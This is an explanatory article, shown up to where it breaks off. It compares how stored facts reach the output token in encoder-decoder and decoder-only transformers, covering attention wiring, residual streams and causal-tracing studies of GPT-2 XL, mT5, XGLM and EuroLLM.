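# How factual information reaches the output token in encoder-decoder and decoder-only transformers, and what this means for interpretability

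## The two architectures and the question of where a fact travels

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text pieces and computes which piece is likely to come next. Almost all large language models are transformers. The original 2017 design had an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the output using the encoder's result. Most current models have only a decoder.

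Both designs can complete the sentence "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside such models, have tried to trace how the answer reaches the point where the model produces its next word. Correcting a wrong fact inside a model, or detecting a particular piece of information while the model runs, requires knowing roughly where to look, and that place may differ between the two designs.

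### One sentence in two prompt formats

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Common words are usually one token, and rarer words are split into several. If each word of the example is one token, a decoder-only model receives five tokens ("The", "capital", "of", "France", "is") and predicts the sixth. It makes this prediction at the position of the last token, "is", so any information about France that the prediction uses must reach that position first.

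mT5, a multilingual encoder-decoder model from Google, needs a different prompt. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, which compares mT5 with two decoder-only models, put the sentence into the encoder with a sentinel token, a marker for a gap, where the answer belongs. The decoder receives only a start token and the same sentinel, and the next token it produces should be "Paris". The last token is therefore the sentinel in the decoder, and nothing on the decoder's side mentions France or capitals.

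This format follows from the way Google trained mT5. In the training task, span corruption, a program replaces stretches of text with distinct sentinels, and the model learns to write out the missing stretches. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (Alexander, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) gives about 15% as the usual share of tokens removed. Since a gap can be anywhere, mT5 can also fill the blank at the start of "___ is the capital of France". A decoder-only model only continues a text, so Fierro and colleagues gave their decoder-only models just the sentences that end with the answer. Where a model would first write an article or another filler word, they added that word to the prompt (for mT5, to the decoder's input) so that the answer was always the next token.

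Researchers divide a fact of this kind into a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an object (Paris), which some papers call the attribute. When the object is longer than one token, researchers usually examine only its first token, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

### What a layer does to a token

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes the decoder-only computation, leaving out bias terms and normalization steps. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that is the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the version of GPT-2 studied in the paper. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state. Unlike its embedding, the hidden state of "France" after layer 20 can reflect the words before it.

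Each layer has two sublayers, and the first is self-attention. Take the last token, "is". The layer multiplies its hidden state by a learned matrix to get a query. Two other matrices turn the state of every token that "is" may read, itself included, into a key and a value. The dot product of the query with a key is a single number, higher when the two match better. After scaling, a function called softmax converts these numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

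weight on token j = softmax over j of (q · kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the query, kⱼ is the key of token j, and d is the length of these vectors. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If "France" gets a weight of 0.7, the result consists mostly of the value computed from "France". A layer runs several such attention heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and adds up their outputs. In a decoder, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. The output at "France" can therefore include information from "capital" but not from "is". An encoder has no such mask, so the output at each token can include information from tokens on both sides.

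The second sublayer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron). It multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It does this for each token separately, so attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. Geva and colleagues base their experiments on this fact.

Both sublayers add their output to the state that is already there. For one token in a decoder-only model, the step from layer l to the next is

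hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + sₗ + fₗ

where h is the hidden state, s the output of self-attention and f the output of the MLP. In most models the MLP works on the sum of h and s. In some, such as GPT-J, both sublayers start from h, but the update is still a sum. Written out over all L layers, the final state is the embedding plus every addition along the way:

h_L = h₀ + (s₀ + f₀) + (s₁ + f₁) + … + (s_L₋₁ + f_L₋₁)

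This running sum is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can take out a single term and examine what it contributed to the answer.

In an encoder-decoder model the encoder's layers follow the same two-term update without the mask. The decoder's layers have a third sublayer, cross-attention, between the other two:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + sₗ + cₗ + fₗ

The term c works like self-attention except for the source of its inputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the queries as coming from the decoder token and the keys and values as coming from the encoder's final output, with no mask. Each decoder layer has its own matrices for computing keys and values, but every layer applies them to the same encoder states.

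After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. Many models reuse the embedding matrix for this. The product is a score for each entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gets the fact right, "Paris" has the highest probability.

### Stored facts, supplied facts and transport

The word "Paris" does not occur in the prompt, so the link between France and Paris has to come from the model's parameters, the numbers in these matrices that are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. A different prompt could supply the answer itself: "In this story the capital of France is Lyon. In this story, the capital of France is". Here a model can get the right answer by copying a word from earlier in the text. The experiments on mT5 and its decoder-only counterparts concern facts stored in the parameters,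 and their findings about how "Paris" reaches the output may not apply to answers given in the prompt, such as "Lyon".

How a fact reaches the output is also a separate question from where it is stored. Much of the earlier research looked for where in the parameters facts are stored, and several studies pointed to the MLPs, which can be described as a kind of memory that returns a stored vector when the input matches a pattern. Geva and colleagues asked how the model gets from the stored fact to a prediction. Knowing where the fact is stored does not answer this, because the model must combine the subject with the relation somewhere, and the equations above do not specify where.

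A transformer could complete "The capital of France is" in several ways. An MLP could act on the token "France" in an early layer and write facts about France, including Paris, into its hidden state, where the last token could attend to them later. Or the last token could first gather "France" and "capital of" through attention, and an MLP at that position could then produce "Paris". An attention head's matrices could also turn a vector for France into a vector for Paris while moving it to the last token. In mT5, the fact could come from either the encoder or the decoder. If the encoder has already written Paris into its states, cross-attention only has to select it. Otherwise, cross-attention carries something closer to the question than to the answer, and the decoder's parameters have to supply the rest.

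All of these would produce the same output, so testing a model's answers cannot tell them apart. Researchers have to measure or alter the network's internal states.

### Which models use which design

Decoder-only models, including the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, dominate. The best-known encoder-decoder models are T5, its multilingual version mT5, and BART. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), encoder-decoder models remain standard in translation, summarization and speech recognition, though decoder-only models are taking over these uses too.

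It is less clear that the older encoder-decoder design lost on merit. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute the shift mostly to the success of the GPT models. To compare the two designs, they trained pairs of models from scratch at five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, on roughly 1.6 trillion tokens. They called the encoder-decoder version RedLLM and the decoder-only version DecLLM. At equal parameter counts, DecLLM predicted text better but took about twice the computation to train. As computation increased, both improved at nearly the same rate, and DecLLM usually gave the better result for a given amount of computation, especially a large one.

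Straight after pretraining, RedLLM was far behind DecLLM at answering questions with few or no worked examples in the prompt. After instruction tuning both models, which means training them on many tasks phrased as instructions, RedLLM did about as well as DecLLM or better across 13 tasks and ran considerably faster. Some of RedLLM's task performance seems to come from the encoder reading in both directions. Letting DecLLM read its input the same way raised its scores a good deal, and it overtook RedLLM when the prompt had no worked examples. RedLLM still gave better quality for a given amount of computation at run time.

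Alexander and colleagues got a much worse result for the standard encoder-decoder. Their largest one had 100 million parameters and 1 billion training tokens, and its prediction error was about 0.7 nats higher than that of a matched decoder-only model (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). They blame span corruption, which provides a training signal on only about 15% of the tokens. RedLLM instead learned to predict the second half of each passage from the first. The RedLLM experiments went up to models 80 times larger, so they are probably the better guide to what the design can do at a useful size.

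Google DeepMind has since released new models that it calls encoder-decoders, including the small open family that Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) describe in *T5Gemma 2*. The most recent is DiffusionGemma, which was added to the Hugging Face model library in June 2026. It starts from a block of 256 random tokens and refines the whole block over about 12 passes on average. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) calls it an encoder-decoder transformer and an inversion of T5, because the part that reads the prompt has a causal mask and the part that writes the output does not.

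The encoder-decoder label is misleading about the path a fact takes. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* explains that a single network switches between reading the prompt and writing the output. The writing pass reads a cache from the reading pass, which holds separate keys and values for each layer. Each layer of the writing pass therefore reads the prompt as it was represented at the same depth in the reading pass, much as in a decoder-only model. In mT5, by contrast, even the first decoder layer reads the encoder's final output.

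That contrast gives a reason to expect facts to travel differently in the two types, but a difference alone would not show that the architecture caused it. Even RedLLM and DecLLM, which shared their training data, had different training tasks. Researchers have instead compared factual recall in mT5 and two decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM, which differ from mT5 in size and training data as well as training task. We therefore need to know at which positions and in which layers information about the answer appears in each type of model and, if these differ, whether the architecture is the reason.

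## What the wiring allows the last token to read

### Which states each layer reads

Both designs use the same attention formula. They differ in the states from which a layer computes its keys and values. Number the layers from 1 and write h(j, l) for the state of token j after layer l, with h(j, 0) for its embedding. In a decoder-only model, layer l computes

key of token j = Kₗ · h(j, l−1)

value of token j = Vₗ · h(j, l−1)

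Here Kₗ and Vₗ are that layer's key and value matrices. When the last token of "The capital of France is" attends to "France" at layer 21, it reads the state of "France" after layer 20. At layer 22, it reads the state after layer 21. No layer can read an older state, although the residual stream may still contain what earlier layers added.

For an encoder-decoder model, write e(j) for the state of input token j after the encoder's last layer. Cross-attention in decoder layer l computes

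key of token j = Kₗ · e(j)

value of token j = Vₗ · e(j)

Only the matrices depend on the decoder layer l, and every layer reads the same encoder state. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, defines cross-attention this way, and mT5 uses the same design. The equations in Fierro and colleagues' mT5 study can mislead because they attach a layer number to the encoder states, as if decoder layer 5 read encoder layer 5. The study's discussion makes clear, however, that every decoder layer has access to the same encoder states.

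An encoder-decoder would be close to a decoder-only model if each decoder layer read the encoder layer at its own depth. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2023) used this idea to compare the two designs in *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?*. They rewrote a decoder-only model as an encoder-decoder with five changes, including this connection between layers, which they call layer-wise coordination. They think it helps because it gives the decoder access to several levels of information about the input. The other changes concern shared parameters, position numbering, the training loss, and a single attention step that covers both input and output.

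### Fixed over time, changing with depth

When researchers describe the states in a decoder-only model as evolving, they mean from layer to layer, not from one generated word to the next. Once the model has processed the prompt, it caches the keys and values and reuses them for every later token. Because of the causal mask, "France" has exactly the same states after the model has produced "Paris" as it had before. Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, contrast this cache with an encoder's output, which the model computes once and leaves fixed during generation. The prompt's states therefore stay fixed during generation in both designs, but a decoder-only model with 48 layers has 48 readable versions of "France", one for each layer, while all the decoder layers in an encoder-decoder model share a single version.

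A single version of a token's encoder state can still supply different information to different decoder layers. Suppose the encoder state of "France" were just two numbers, one representing its capital and the other its language. The value matrix of decoder layer 3 could pass on the first number and drop the second, and the value matrix of layer 10 could do the reverse. The queries also differ because the last token's state changes between decoder layers, so layer 3 might attend mostly to "capital" and layer 10 mostly to "France".

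The same holds for some recent decoder-only models in which several layers share a source to save memory. *HySparse2* (2026) describes a design in which upper layers build their keys and values from the states of lower layers. Each upper layer has its own matrices, so layers with a common source still have distinct keys and values. Xian (2026), in *Shared Global KV with Layer-Specific Local History*, measured how much sharing hurts performance in a small decoder-only model with 126 million parameters and 16 layers. The lower eight layers finish first and supply one set of keys and values, which all eight upper layers read. This is even more restrictive than mT5, where each decoder layer makes its own keys and values.

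Each upper layer in Xian's model also reads more up-to-date states of the last 128 tokens. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 1.4% compared with a version in which that second source contained only the current token. In another test, with two training runs per version, perplexity rose by only 0.03% when neighbouring upper layers computed these local keys and values from the same states with separate matrices, but by 0.37% when they shared the finished keys and values. So separate matrices seem to make up for most of the loss from sharing a source, at least between neighbouring layers, whose states are probably similar anyway. The experiments measured general text prediction, and factual recall could depend more on the source.

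These designs also show that not every decoder-only model follows the simple rule in the first pair of equations. In two small models in Google's Gemma 4 family, later layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers, according to Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*. Anyone tracing a fact through such a model has to check what each layer reads. The older decoder-only models in the factual-recall studies (GPT-2, GPT-J, XGLM and EuroLLM) do not share keys and values across layers.

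### "Paris" at layer 20

The version of mT5 that Fierro and colleagues studied has 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers in one stack. Suppose that in both models a sublayer of layer 20 adds a vector for "Paris" to the state of "France".

In the decoder-only model, the last token can read "Paris" at any of the 28 layers from layer 21 on. If it does so at layer 21, that layer's MLP and the 27 later layers can still process the result, for example by putting the answer into the right language or raising its score above that of "Lyon".

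In the encoder-decoder model, four more encoder layers come first. If "Paris" survives them, all 24 decoder layers can read it. After a read in the first decoder layer, that layer's MLP and 23 further layers remain. The numbers change with the layer at which "Paris" first appears, as long as no later layer erases it:

| Layer that adds "Paris" to "France" | Layers that can read it, decoder-only (48) | Decoder layers that can read it, encoder-decoder (24 + 24) |
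|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 (layers 6 to 48) | 24 |
| 20 | 28 (layers 21 to 48) | 24 |
| 24 | 24 (layers 25 to 48) | 24 |
| 40 | 8 (layers 41 to 48) | none, since "France" has only 24 layers |

In the decoder-only model, each extra layer spent processing the subject before the last token reads from it leaves one fewer layer for processing at the last token. In the encoder-decoder model, the encoder can use up to 24 layers, its full depth, on the subject without reducing the number available to the decoder.

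The early decoder layers of an encoder-decoder can read every fact in the encoder states, but they may lack the query needed to select the right one. Counting readable layers therefore overstates how much the last token can retrieve. By layer 21 of the decoder-only model, the last token has been through 20 layers and may already contain information from "capital of". In mT5, the last token starts with nothing from the prompt, since the decoder's input is the same for every fact (unless the experimenter has added a filler word). The first decoder layer therefore sends the same query to the encoder whether the prompt is about the capital of France or the mother tongue of a Polish composer. It can select "Paris" only if the encoder has marked it as the answer, for instance by giving it a key that matches a general query for whatever fills the gap. From the second decoder layer on, the query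 can include information that earlier layers have read.

Information can also be lost at the top of the encoder. Sublayers only add to the residual stream, but one addition can cancel an earlier one. If layer 20 adds a vector p for "Paris" and layer 23 adds −p, the state of "France" after layer 23 no longer contains p. In the decoder-only model, the last token could have read "Paris" at layers 21, 22 and 23, so the cancellation may not matter. In the encoder-decoder model, the decoder starts only after the encoder has finished, so none of its layers can read "Paris" from "France".

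Another copy of "Paris" may still reach the decoder. In layers 21 to 23, encoder self-attention could have moved "Paris" from "France" to another token, such as the sentinel in the encoder's input, and that copy might survive to the top layer. The decoder's own parameters might also produce "Paris" again from a state that only identifies France. But finding "Paris" at encoder layer 20 is not enough to show that the decoder used it from there. In a decoder-only model, the last token would at least read the layer 20 state directly.

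How often encoders lose such information depends on their training, which gives some reason to expect that they keep what the decoder needs. A decoder-only model normally learns to predict the next token at every position, so its last layers at "France" have to prepare the word that follows "France", and "Paris" could interfere with that prediction. Fu and colleagues note that the training loss of a standard encoder-decoder covers only the output, so its encoder has no next word to prepare. Training rewards the encoder's last layer only for being useful to the decoder. Even so, the last layer need not be the best one for every purpose, since Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) found in *DecoderLens* that low and intermediate encoder layers solve simpler subtasks with high precision.

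### Which words can shape the subject's state

The causal mask makes a second difference, which depends on word order. In "The capital of France is", the relation comes before the subject, so even a decoder-only model can write something about capitals into the state of "France". In "France's capital is" and "France's official language is", the relation comes after the subject. In a decoder-only model, the state of "France" at each layer is then the same in both prompts, because the tokens up to that point are identical, and training cannot change this. That state can contain both facts, but the model has to select the relevant one at a later token.

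An encoder has no such restriction. "France" can read "capital" in the first encoder layer, and the remaining 23 layers can process the combination. The encoder may therefore compute "Paris" before the decoder begins, though the wiring doesn't require it.

The mask can make a large difference when a model has to compare several parts of a prompt. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 decoder-only models multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3% correct when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and options, which was about as low as when Ok and Lee left the passage out. The gap was 14.7 points, compared with 2.3 points for Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned encoder-decoder, and almost none for encoder-only models such as BERT.

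This comparison of architectures is weak evidence by itself, because a model that does badly in both orders also has a small gap. Ok and Lee's interventions on the decoder-only models are more convincing. Ok and Lee copied the hidden states of the options from a run with the passage first into a run with the passage last, which raised accuracy by 6 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. Both changes close part of the gap by giving the last token access to options that the model has processed together with the passage. In the opposite experiment, they put the passage first but blocked the options from reading it. Accuracy fell to 42.5%, well below the ordinary passage-last result, so the block must have disrupted more than word order does.

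These questions test the use of facts supplied in the input, not recall of stored facts. The result is still relevant to recall because it shows that when the mask prevents earlier tokens from combining information, the last token does not always make up for it. But selecting one fact about France may be much easier to do late than comparing four options with a long passage.

Gu and colleagues give an example with images, using Google's decoder-only Gemma 3 models and T5Gemma 2, an encoder-decoder that Google made from them. Both turn an image into 256 tokens. In T5Gemma 2's encoder, the image tokens can read the user's question, so a chart's states can depend on what the user asks. In Gemma 3, the image tokens can read each other but not a question that comes after the image, so the same states have to serve for any question.

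To save computation, Gu and colleagues deleted image tokens after the fifth layer. They trained a small component, a gate, that scores each token's hidden state and removes the lowest-scoring tokens. With 80% of the image tokens removed, the gate beat the best competing method across ten benchmarks by an average of 3.8 points in T5Gemma 2 and 3.6 points in Gemma 3. The leads were similar even though the gate can take the question into account only in T5Gemma 2. The two models differed in size, so this is not a clean comparison of architectures, but it suggests that a model can have question-specific states available and gain little from them on a particular task.

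Deletion also affects the two models differently because their layers read different things. When the T5Gemma 2 encoder drops a token after layer 5, the token is missing from the encoder's final output, so no decoder layer can read it. Gemma 3 has already cached the keys and values of the complete prompt for layers 1 to 5, so those layers can still read the deleted tokens while the model writes its answer, and only the later layers cannot.

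Standard encoder-decoder and decoder-only models differ in both masking and whether the source is fixed, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. Adding a prefix language model to the comparison can, because it has one stack and reads states layer by layer, like a decoder-only model, but lets input tokens attend to each other in both directions. Fu and colleagues trained small versions of all three on translation, with six layers each. Averaged over 13 language directions, the encoder-decoder scored 31.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, the prefix model 31.4, and the ordinary decoder-only model 30.5. Lifting the mask on the input thus recovered about two-thirds of the difference, even though the encoder-decoder had 60% more parameters. Zhang and colleagues also saw an improvement when they let DecLLM read its input in both directions. For overall performance,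 then, masking seems to matter more than whether the source is fixed, but the fixed source may matter more for where and when a fact moves.

### T5Gemma 2 and merged attention

T5Gemma 2 departs from the layout of mT5 in one respect. Its decoder has a single attention sublayer in place of separate self-attention and cross-attention. Zhang and colleagues, who built the model, call this merged attention. Let X be the matrix of decoder states entering the layer, one row per token, and H the matrix of final encoder states. For one attention head, the layer computes

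Q = X · W_q

K = [X; H] · W_k

V = [X; H] · W_v

output = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d) · V · W_o

[X; H] is the matrix X with the rows of H added below it. The W's are the layer's learned matrices, d is the length of a query, and a mask removes later decoder tokens. H is the same in every decoder layer, as in mT5, so the argument about reading and overwriting applies unchanged.

Merged attention changes the softmax. In mT5, the cross-attention weights add up to one over the encoder tokens alone, whatever the scores in self-attention. In T5Gemma 2, the weights add up to one over encoder and decoder tokens together, so more weight on one group means less on the other. For example, if the exponentials of the scores sum to 6 for the encoder tokens and 2 for the decoder tokens, the encoder tokens get three quarters of the weight.

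Fu and colleagues analysed this kind of competition in decoder-only models. As a model writes a longer output, more tokens compete with the input for attention, and the output of the attention step becomes less sensitive to the input. Their bound on this sensitivity contains the term 1/N for separate cross-attention and 1/(N + i) for joint attention, where N is the number of input tokens and i is the number of output tokens so far. The effect should be small for a factual prompt with a one-word answer, because i is tiny, but it could matter in a long answer.

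Merging self-attention and cross-attention makes the encoder's contribution harder to isolate. Researchers can measure the cross-attention term c in each layer of mT5 by itself, but in T5Gemma 2 they would first have to split the sum of weighted values into the parts from encoder and decoder tokens. The sum can be split this way, but the normalization that follows applies one common scale to both parts.

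Zhang and colleagues tested the change in an earlier model with about 2 billion parameters each in the encoder and decoder, trained on 400 billion tokens. Averaged over a set of benchmarks, separate attention scored 47.8 points and merged attention 47.5. They accepted the 0.3-point loss because merging removed 6.5% of the parameters. They rejected another variant, which kept cross-attention only in the decoder layers whose self-attention covers the whole text. It scored 46.5, 1.3 points below separate attention. The paper says this variant kept cross-attention in one layer in six, but the parameter counts fit one in two better, since merging removed 368 million parameters and this variant removed exactly half as many.

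Whichever it was, the drop in performance suggests that the decoder layers do not all get the same information from their reads, even though they all read the same encoder states. We cannot tell from an average over benchmarks whether this holds for factual recall in particular.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the pretrained T5Gemma 2 with 4 billion parameters each in its encoder and decoder scored 53.1, while the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 it came from scored 65.7. At 1 billion parameters, the scores were 29.0 and 39.8. These gaps alone do not establish that a fixed encoder output conveys facts poorly.

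The smallest models do not fit that conclusion. At 270 million parameters, T5Gemma 2 scored 14.8 and Gemma 3 scored 14.3, although their wiring differs in the same way. Training history could also explain the larger models' results. Google started the encoder and decoder of T5Gemma 2 from Gemma 3's parameters, then trained them on about 2 trillion more tokens, mostly with gap-filling tasks. The parameters may have lost some facts during that training. On DROP, where each question comes with a passage that contains the evidence, the 4-billion-parameter T5Gemma 2 scored 66.7 and Gemma 3 scored 60.3. This is consistent with T5Gemma 2 having lost stored facts but still transporting information well, though an encoder without a mask also helps with reading comprehension.

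A wrong answer to "What is the capital of France?" could mean that the parameters no longer contain the fact, that the encoder never retrieved it, that a later layer overwrote it, or that the decoder failed to select it. A score does not distinguish between these cases or show how the model reached a right answer.

### What training has to settle

The wiring limits what the last token can read, and within those limits training determines when it reads and what it finds. Fierro and colleagues suggest that because the prompt's states change from layer to layer in a decoder-only model, the last token learns to attend to each piece of information at the layers where it is most prominent. The mT5 decoder has the same states available at every layer, so in their account it does not need to attend to them early or in separate stages, and does not learn to. They proposed this to explain their own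 measurements, so it still needs to be tested on other evidence.

In a decoder-only model, if the state of "France" becomes useful only after some middle layer, blocking the last token from reading it should do little damage before that layer and a lot after it. The effect of blocking is harder to predict in an encoder-decoder model. The decoder can read the finished encoder states at every layer, but it may still read them late because it has to build a query before it can select the right fact. If blocking hurts mT5 mostly in late decoder layers, the cause would have to lie in the decoder, since the encoder states were ready from the start.

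A more direct way to test whether the encoder combines subject and relation is to run mT5 on "France's capital is ___" and "France's official language is ___", then copy the final encoder state of "France" from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from "French" to "Paris", the encoder had already written question-specific information into that state. If nothing changes, the state probably contains general information about France, or the decoder takes the answer from another token. In a decoder-only model, the same swap must leave the answer unchanged because the two states are identical, so it can serve as a check that the experiment works. Questions that need two facts in sequence would depend more on the order of layers.

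None of these tests would show that the fixed source causes a difference between mT5 and the decoder-only models. Showing that would require two models that are alike in everything else. *Encoder-Decoder Diffusion Language Models for Efficient Training and Inference* (2025) describes a suitable pair, built for a different purpose. In one version, the decoder receives only the encoder's last hidden states, and in the other, each decoder layer reads the keys and values of a corresponding encoder layer. If facts reached the output at different depths in two such models after the same training, the fixed source would be the likely reason.

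## Restoring clean states: causal tracing in both architectures

Causal tracing tests whether restoring a single internal state recovers an answer that the model no longer gives. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 recalls facts. Fierro and colleagues later applied it to an encoder-decoder model (mT5) and two decoder-only models (XGLM and EuroLLM), so similar measurements exist for both architectures.

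### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing runs the same prompt three times. In the clean run, the model completes "The capital of France is", and the researcher saves all its hidden states. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embedding of "France". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, which usually stops the model from answering correctly. The third run starts with the same noise, but at one token and one layer the researcher replaces the noisy state with the saved clean one and lets the computation continue. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, the clean state carried information that helps produce that answer.

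Two differences summarize the outcome:

total effect = P_clean − P_corrupted

indirect effect = P_restored − P_corrupted

Each P is the probability of "Paris" in that run. Say it is 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, and restoring the state of "France" after layer 12 raises it to 0.40. The indirect effect is then 0.30, or 60% of the total effect of 0.50. Restoring the state of "is" after layer 12 might raise the probability to only 0.12, an indirect effect of 0.02. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of indirect effects, and averaging the maps over many facts gives the average indirect effect.

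Two results on this map are certain in advance. Restoring the last token's final state always recovers the original answer in full, because the model computes its output from that state alone. If the subject is a single token, restoring its embedding does the same, because this removes the noise. The map is therefore informative only between these two points.

Researchers can also restore the output of a single sublayer, which replaces one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream. Restoring one term rarely makes a visible difference, so they usually restore the MLP outputs, or the attention outputs, of several neighbouring layers at once.

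### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring clean states had strong effects in two regions. The first was at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in "The Space Needle"), where restoring the state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring ten neighbouring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The second region was at the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers, where attention mattered more than the MLPs. They called the first region the early site and the second the late site, although the early site includes middle layers as well as lower ones.

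Meng and colleagues then tested what the MLPs do at the early site. They restored a clean state at the subject's last token but froze the later MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. Restoring a state from the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring one from higher layers worked about as well as before. A low-layer state therefore helps only because later MLPs process it, while a higher-layer state already contains the result of that processing. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not have a comparable effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject and add them to its state, and that attention in higher layers then copies these properties to the prompt's last token.

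### The same experiment on mT5, XGLM and EuroLLM

Fierro and colleagues took their facts from mParaRel, a collection of Wikidata fact triplets with sentence templates in 45 languages, and used English and ten others. For each fact, they tried every available template and kept the fact if the model produced the exact object for at least one. If several templates worked, they picked one at random. They removed prompts that give the answer away, such as "Microsoft Outlook is developed by".

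| | mT5-xl | XGLM | EuroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | encoder-decoder | decoder-only | decoder-only |
| Parameters | 3.7 billion | 7.5 billion | 9 billion |
| Layers | 24 + 24 | 32 | 42 |
| Languages in training data | 101 | 30 | 35 |
| Correct facts, English | 1,543 | 1,812 | 2,332 |
| Correct facts, Arabic | 488 | 811 | 1,790 |
| Correct facts, Japanese | 358 | 6 | 42 |
| Layers restored together (sublayers) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

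Languages with very few correct answers were excluded. These were Japanese, Hebrew and Persian for both decoder-only models, and also Korean for XGLM. Each model was traced on the facts it got right, so the facts differed across the three models. The prompt formats also differed, so the input sentences were partly different. Differences between the maps can come from these choices as well as from the models.

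Fierro and colleagues based their main conclusions on the answer's score before softmax, the logit, because probabilities exaggerated the effect of some tokens. The two scales can differ a lot. If the other scores stay the same, raising the answer's logit by 2 lifts a probability of 1% to about 7%, but a probability of 50% to 88%. (The logit formula in the paper has its two terms in the wrong order, which would make helpful restorations negative.)

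EuroLLM had an early site much like GPT-2 XL's, in the earlier-layer MLPs at the subject's last token. XGLM had no early site, even in English. In mT5, the early site spanned all 24 encoder layers, and the subject's first token mattered almost as much as its last. These patterns were very similar across languages.

All three models also had a late site just before the final layers, but MLPs were important there as well as attention, whereas attention had dominated in GPT-2 XL. If late MLPs help produce the answer, the computation at the last token does more than copy information already in the subject's state.

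Another explanation is that some of the correct answers were lucky. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish. They examined a standard causal tracing set of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. They judged that the model probably used such shortcuts for 510 of them and that 365 were too obscure for it to have memorized. They then built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, shortcuts and guesses, and traced GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on each. Exact recall depended on MLPs in the middle layers, as Meng and colleagues had found, but shortcuts and guesses depended heavily on late MLPs at the last token.

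The role of the late MLPs in the multilingual models could therefore partly reflect guessing. Fierro and colleagues kept a fact if the model succeeded on at least one template, whereas Saynova and colleagues counted a prediction as confident only if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. But the standard GPT-2 XL facts also contain guesses and shortcuts, and attention still dominated the late site in that model. Guessing could explain the difference only if it were more common in the multilingual models, which is plausible for languages in which they know few facts but less so for English.

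### Why the whole encoder might matter

The connection between encoder and decoder could be a simple explanation for the long site in mT5. In a decoder-only model, restoring the state of "France" helps only if a later layer still reads it. If the last token has already received the relevant information from "France" by layer 25, restoring a clean state at layer 30 is too late. In mT5, the decoder reads "France" only after the encoder has finished, so a clean state restored at encoder layer 5, 15 or 24 should still be in time.

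This explanation holds only if the decoder reads the relevant information from the position of "France" itself. If the encoder moved that information to another token in its middle layers, such as the sentinel, and the decoder read only that token, restoring "France" near the top would come too late in mT5 as well. The long site suggests that the decoder does rely on the subject's position, which fits the results of experiments that block attention to it.

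The argument applies only to whole states, but Fierro and colleagues also found the long site in the MLPs. A state contains everything that earlier layers have added, while an MLP output contains only what that MLP adds. Suppose the MLP in encoder layer 10 writes "Paris" into the state of "France" and the later MLPs add nothing relevant. Restoring the complete state after layer 20 brings "Paris" back, but restoring only the MLP outputs of layers 19 to 21 does not, because those outputs never contained it.

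In a decoder-only model, an MLP near the top may add useful information at "France" after attention from the last token has stopped drawing on that position, whereas even the last MLP in an encoder can affect what the decoder receives. Restoring an MLP output could therefore have an effect at any encoder layer, but only if that output contains something the decoder uses. The late encoder MLPs might recall further facts about France, or they might just strengthen information that is already there. A clean MLP output is computed from a clean input, so it can help to identify France even if that MLP recalls nothing. Freezing the later MLPs, as Meng and colleagues did in GPT-2 XL, would help to separate these possibilities in mT5.

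Even the map of whole states does not show what the encoder has computed. Restoring the embedding of "France" can bring back "Paris", although the embedding only identifies the word. If restoring the state at encoder layer 20 brings back "Paris", that state may already contain "Paris", or it may contain a good description of France from which the decoder retrieves the capital using its own parameters. Causal tracing cannot distinguish these cases because both produce the same output.

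### When the answer is in the text

*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) traces another encoder-decoder, Atlas. Atlas combines a search component with a T5 language model, which reads a retrieved passage along with the question. The researchers kept only questions that Atlas answers correctly both with and without a passage, so the model knew the facts and could copy the answers from the passage. They then replaced the answer in the passage with a wrong one of the same type.

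For the question "What is the capital of Sweden?", small changes to the passage made a large difference:

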